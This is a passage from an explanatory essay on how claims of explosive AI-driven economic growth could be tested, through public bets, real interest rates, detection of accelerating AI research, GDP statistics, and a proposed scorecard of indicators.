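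The correction may differ for MacAskill, whose winnings would go to a charity working on AI safety or other threats to humanity's survival. In a boom, that work might be more urgent, or it might already have plenty of rich donors. People also bet for reasons other than profit, such as publicity for their views. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with Moll but considers the disagreement genuine on both sides.

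It is also unclear how much an onlooker should learn from the result, because the bettors did not publish their probabilities. Suppose the fast-growth side gave a boom a 40% chance and the sceptics gave it 2%. A boom would then be much stronger evidence for the fast-growth side than the lack of one would be for the sceptics. After a boom, an onlooker who started out trusting both equally should put 95% of their trust in the fast-growth side, which had considered the boom 20 times as likely. If no boom came, they should put only 62% in the sceptics, because even the fast-growth side had thought this outcome more likely than not.

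### Two older bets

Matthew Barnett, who won his bet with Caplan on the exam question, has made two similar bets on growth by 2043. Caplan gives the terms of both.

| | August 2026 bet | Barnett and Sanders | Barnett and Caplan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantity | US real GDP per person | World output or world energy use | World output |
| Required rise over the previous peak | 15% | 30% | 30% |
| Deadline | End of 2033 | 1 January 2043 | 1 January 2043 |
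| Fast-growth stake | $60,000 | $1,000 | $500 |
| Sceptics' stake | $240,000 | $4,000 | $2,000 |
| Payments keep pace with | Consumer prices | A US share fund | US share prices |

All three bets use odds of 4 to 1, though the sceptics' views differ. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) puts the chance of AI that could do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less at below 1%. If Sanders considered explosive growth equally unlikely, he expected to win about $950 on average from a $1,000 bet. He could have offered 50 to 1 and still expected a profit, so the bet was a very mild test of his stated view.

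Barnett's bets deal with the falling value of money more directly. The loser of each bet pays whatever an investment made in US shares in July 2023 is worth at the time. Caplan chose this because $2,000 would be "a trivial sum in 2043" if Barnett were right. It works only if share prices rise in a boom, which isn't certain. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) explain in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* that faster growth would raise future profits but also interest rates, and higher interest rates make future profits worth less today.

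Sanders also agreed to pay if world energy use rises 30% above its previous peak. Energy use is a physical quantity, so measuring it doesn't require valuing free services or choosing a price index. But this condition gives Barnett a second way to win at the same odds, and the economy could grow very fast without such a rise in energy use if AI made machines much more efficient.

The 30% threshold is the usual one for explosive growth and is much harder to reach by accident than 15%. But in explaining why he expects to win, Caplan asks how world output could "more than double in a year", which is over three times the growth the bet requires. His argument about slow building permits may still hold at 30%, but the slip shows how easily people argue about a more extreme claim than the one they agreed to test.

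### Interest rates as a test

Bond prices depend on many more people than a bet does, and those investors have far more money at stake. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that if investors expected explosive growth, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be very high. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, which pushes rates up.

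The simplest version of this argument is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, g is the growth of consumption per person, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another (a different σ from the one for bottlenecks). With ρ = 1% and σ = 1, growth of 1% implies an interest rate of 2%, while growth of 30% implies 31%.

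Fear of extinction would also raise interest rates, because people have little reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Very high rates could therefore mean that investors expect either a boom or a catastrophe. Low rates are more informative, because they suggest that investors expect neither.

Chow and colleagues used inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with prices, to test the link between interest rates and growth. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the next 10 to 20 years. In surveys of professional forecasters covering up to 89 countries, higher real rates also tended to accompany higher expected growth. This is good evidence for ordinary growth rates, but the periods overlap and none includes explosive growth.

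Current rates are high by recent standards but far below 31%. Ten-year US government bonds yielded 2.95% above inflation in early December 2026 (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026). At an auction in August, 30-year bonds sold at a real yield of 2.973%, the highest in nearly 25 years (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026). Investors clearly don't think 30% growth is likely in the next decade or two.

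That does not mean they rule it out. Suppose they saw a 20% chance that growth would jump from 2% to 15% for the second half of a ten-year bond's life. With the same values of ρ and σ, the ten-year real rate would be about 3.9%, compared with 3.0% if they expected growth to stay at 2%. Real rates often move by that much over a few years for other reasons, and they can also move quickly. EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026) reports that the ten-year real yield rose by 0.29 points in ten days in November.

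Halperin accepts a similar limit. He said in an interview recorded in March 2026 (Mercatus Center, *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, 2026) that interest rates were evidence against 30% growth soon, but that an expectation of 5% growth would be hard to detect in them. Interest rates therefore can't settle the dispute between Moll, who considers 4–5% reasonable, and economists who expect 2.5%.

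A bigger difficulty is that analysts disagree about why rates have risen. *What is Driving Up Yields?* (Clark Center Forum, 2026) reports that the ordinary ten-year yield, which includes expected inflation, rose from about 4.3% early in 2026 to above 5.3% in October. Strategists at the bank ING attributed about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, mostly through higher growth expectations (*AI is quietly driving US Treasury yields higher*, The News International, 2026). Growth expectations were the main driver by the measure used in *Why the surge in bond yields could be a positive* (Phillips, 2026). But *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (Brooks, 2026) attributes the rise to government deficits, because long-term yields barely moved when AI shares fell sharply in early November.

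Research covering a longer period finds little sign that AI has raised interest rates. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, studied the natural rate of interest, the short-term real rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Many estimates of it have risen by about one percentage point since 2020. If AI news had caused this rise, most of it should have happened around AI announcements. But the estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points over the three-day periods around major model releases. Government budget news explained about a fifth of the rise, and the rest is unexplained.

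*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) found the same pattern around the dates of 30 releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities and stayed lower for weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters expected general AI to arrive sooner.

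On the simplest reading, good news about AI made investors expect slower growth in consumption, more uncertainty, or a lower chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or the end of scarcity. Andrews and Farboodi also discuss explanations compatible with faster growth. AI might shift income towards people who own shares, leaving those who rely on safe bonds poorer and keener to save. Or it might make government bonds safer by improving government finances.

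The economist Caleb Maresca has built a model in which this kind of inequality pushes safe interest rates down even as growth accelerates. Maresca's abstract, in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), describes growth rising from 2% to 11% while the safe rate falls to nearly zero and the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to over 20%. If Maresca is right, low rates on government bonds are no evidence against an approaching boom.

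Chow and colleagues acknowledge other exceptions. Rates might not rise if new products kept extra consumption valuable no matter how rich people became, or if people cared only about how much they consumed compared with others. Greater uncertainty about the future would also push rates down by giving people more reason to save.

Company investment may even suggest the opposite of what bond yields do. Wachter and Wachter infer from the largest technology firms' spending on AI that growth expectations are high, though very uncertain. So interest rates are reasonable evidence that investors are not confident of an explosion soon, but they are a poor way to decide between the two sides, because the sides disagree about which direction rates should move.

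### How soon a research explosion would be visible

In October 2026, Li and colleagues calculated how long an observer in nearly ideal conditions would need to tell accelerating AI research from steady progress. The observer sees every improvement in AI software and when it arrives, and knows the initial pace and exactly how much it would rise after each improvement if research were accelerating. After a fixed number of improvements, the observer must decide which kind of progress is happening, with at most a 5% chance of error in either case.

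Improvements arrive at random, so a few quick ones in a row could be luck. But the expected waiting times under steady and accelerating progress diverge with each improvement. The number of improvements needed to tell the two apart depends on the size of each one. The table uses Chan and colleagues' values for λ and β.

| Effect of each improvement on software quality | Improvements needed | Average time until the decision | Average time left before the model reaches infinity |
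|---|---|---|---|
| 1% better | 130 | 6.6 months | 10 months |
| 10% better | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| Twice as good | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| Ten times as good | 5 | 24.9 months | About 8 days |

The observer can recognise an explosion with more than half the time still left if progress comes in many small steps, but has little warning if progress comes in large leaps. After nine doublings, software would be 512 times as good as at the start, and improvements would be arriving about 11 times as fast.

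Nobody has such clean data. Outsiders see only model releases and selected test results, and even people inside a company would disagree about what counts as one improvement. If the observer didn't know the initial pace, the number needed would probably be about 1.6 times higher, though Li and colleagues haven't proved this. No fixed number would be enough if the observer didn't know how strong the acceleration might be, because a sufficiently weak acceleration looks like steady progress.

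The model also assumes that acceleration begins at a known moment and that the returns to research never change. It leaves out shortages of computing power and data. A real observer might also have evidence beyond the timing of improvements, from interviews, staffing records and direct experiments. Companies could, for example, give some teams much less AI assistance and compare the results. The table is therefore most useful as a warning not to expect a few impressive releases to settle the question quickly.

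### What five years of growth figures can settle

Growth also varies from year to year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Since 2000, US growth has ranged from about −2.6% in 2009 to about 6% in 2021, and its standard deviation, a measure of typical distance from the average, has been about 2 percentage points. Averaging over several years removes much of this noise. If the yearly fluctuations are independent, the standard deviation of a five-year average is

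2/√5 ≈ 0.9 points

Suppose one side expects average growth of 2.5% and the other expects a higher figure. The simplest rule is that the side whose forecast is closer to the actual average wins. The table shows how often this rule would pick the wrong side.

| Higher forecast | Chance of picking the wrong side after five years | Years needed to cut that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 29% | 43 |
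| 5% | 8% | 7 |
| 15% | Practically zero | 1 |

Five years are therefore far more than enough to tell 2.5% from 15%. But it could take four decades to tell 2.5% from 3.5%, the economists' median forecast for 2050 if AI progress is rapid. By then the underlying growth rate would probably have changed.

Intermediate forecasts can be tested, but only over several years. RAND compared a world where AI remains a tool for people with one where it can fully replace them, and found that annual GDP growth was higher in the second by a median of 2.6 percentage points and an average of 3.8. Detecting a gain of 2.6 points would take about six or seven years.

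Even then, the statistics would not identify the cause. *AI, Productivity, and Rates* (Klein, 2026) reports that US output per hour grew by 3.6% a year for about eight years from the mid-1990s, compared with 1.7% before. A similar boom could come from AI or from something else, so a test of moderate forecasts should also compare industries that use AI heavily with those that don't.

### What GDP could miss

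GDP barely counts free services, so a sceptic could win a bet on GDP growth even if people's lives improved enormously. If households had been spending a tenth of their income on advice that AI then provided for free, measured output could even fall by a tenth until the people who used to give that advice produced something else.

GDP would have to miss new value equal to about an eighth of the economy in a single year, though, for free services to make true growth of 15% look like 2.5%. Even Kurzweil's generous estimate for all social media was about 5% of GDP, built up over many years. Missing value on this scale could easily hide the difference between 2.5% and 3.5% growth, but it could hide an explosion in growth only if most of the gains were free.

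A fair test also shouldn't treat weak productivity figures in 2027 or 2028 as decisive. When firms adopt a major new technology, they first spend heavily on training staff and reorganising work. Official statistics miss much of this investment, so productivity can look weak before the measured gains arrive. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes this pattern, known as the productivity J-curve, citing work by Brynjolfsson and others. But believers in the Singularity should say in advance how long the dip could last, because otherwise they could use the J-curve to excuse slow growth indefinitely.

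Another way round the problem is to let a person judge the true value of output. In a further bet, described in *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan agreed that world output would count "conceptually, as opposed to officially", and that he would decide whether a claim of dramatic change was plausible. This allows for gains that official statistics miss, but it works only between people who trust each other. Strangers could instead agree on supplementary measures, such as energy use, house building, life expectancy and the hours of work needed to buy a fixed list of goods.

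### A scorecard

No single result can test all three claims, so the table has one indicator for capability, one for research speed and two for economic growth. Growth has two because automation should speed up before GDP does. The thresholds are illustrative, and both sides would have to accept them and state their probabilities before the results came in. "Believers" are people who expect a claim to come true by about the date shown, or by the end of 2033 for both growth indicators.

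| Claim | Indicator | Date | Believers should lose confidence if | Sceptics should lose confidence if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes very capable | Growth since the end of 2026 in the length of tasks that AI completes half the time | Mid-2028 | It is less than 10-fold | It is more than 40-fold |
| AI research speeds itself up | Time per doubling of software efficiency on a fixed stock of chips, once AI does nearly all the research | End of 2030 | Doublings take longer and longer, or no company has handed its research to AI | Four doublings in a row each take less time than the one before |
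| The economy grows at rates never seen before (early sign) | Share of the remaining human tasks that machines take over each year | Average for 2028–2030 | It is below 3% | It is above 8% |
| The economy grows at rates never seen before (direct test) | Fastest growth of US real GDP per person over its previous peak, measured as in the August 2026 bet | End of 2033 | It never reaches 5% | It passes 10% |

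An outside group such as METR should choose the tasks for the capability test, and developers should not have seen them beforehand. The test should include work with loosely defined goals as well as problems with checkable answers, because AI that excels only at checkable problems would not support the whole claim.

If the order of doubling times were random, each of four successive research doublings would be faster than the one before only once in 24 times. With Chan and colleagues' values, all four would take about 11 months, so the result could come well before 2030 if a company automated its research soon. An outside auditor would need access to the company's records, and the company would have to run comparisons with a fixed amount of computing power even as its supply grew.

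The automation indicator would give a result sooner than GDP. Its 8% threshold is about four times the past pace of automation that Jones and Tonetti estimated, and roughly the pace that double-digit growth would require. Their estimate came from a language model, so a fair test would need better data. Statisticians could follow a fixed sample of jobs, including nursing and construction, and record each year which tasks people still do.

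The test deliberately leaves the range between 5% and 10% GDP growth open. Growth of 7% would be far faster than most economists expect, but well below the explosive growth that many AI insiders consider possible. People who expect an explosion only in the 2050s should change their minds very little if growth stays below 5% until 2033, so they also need to give probabilities for later dates.
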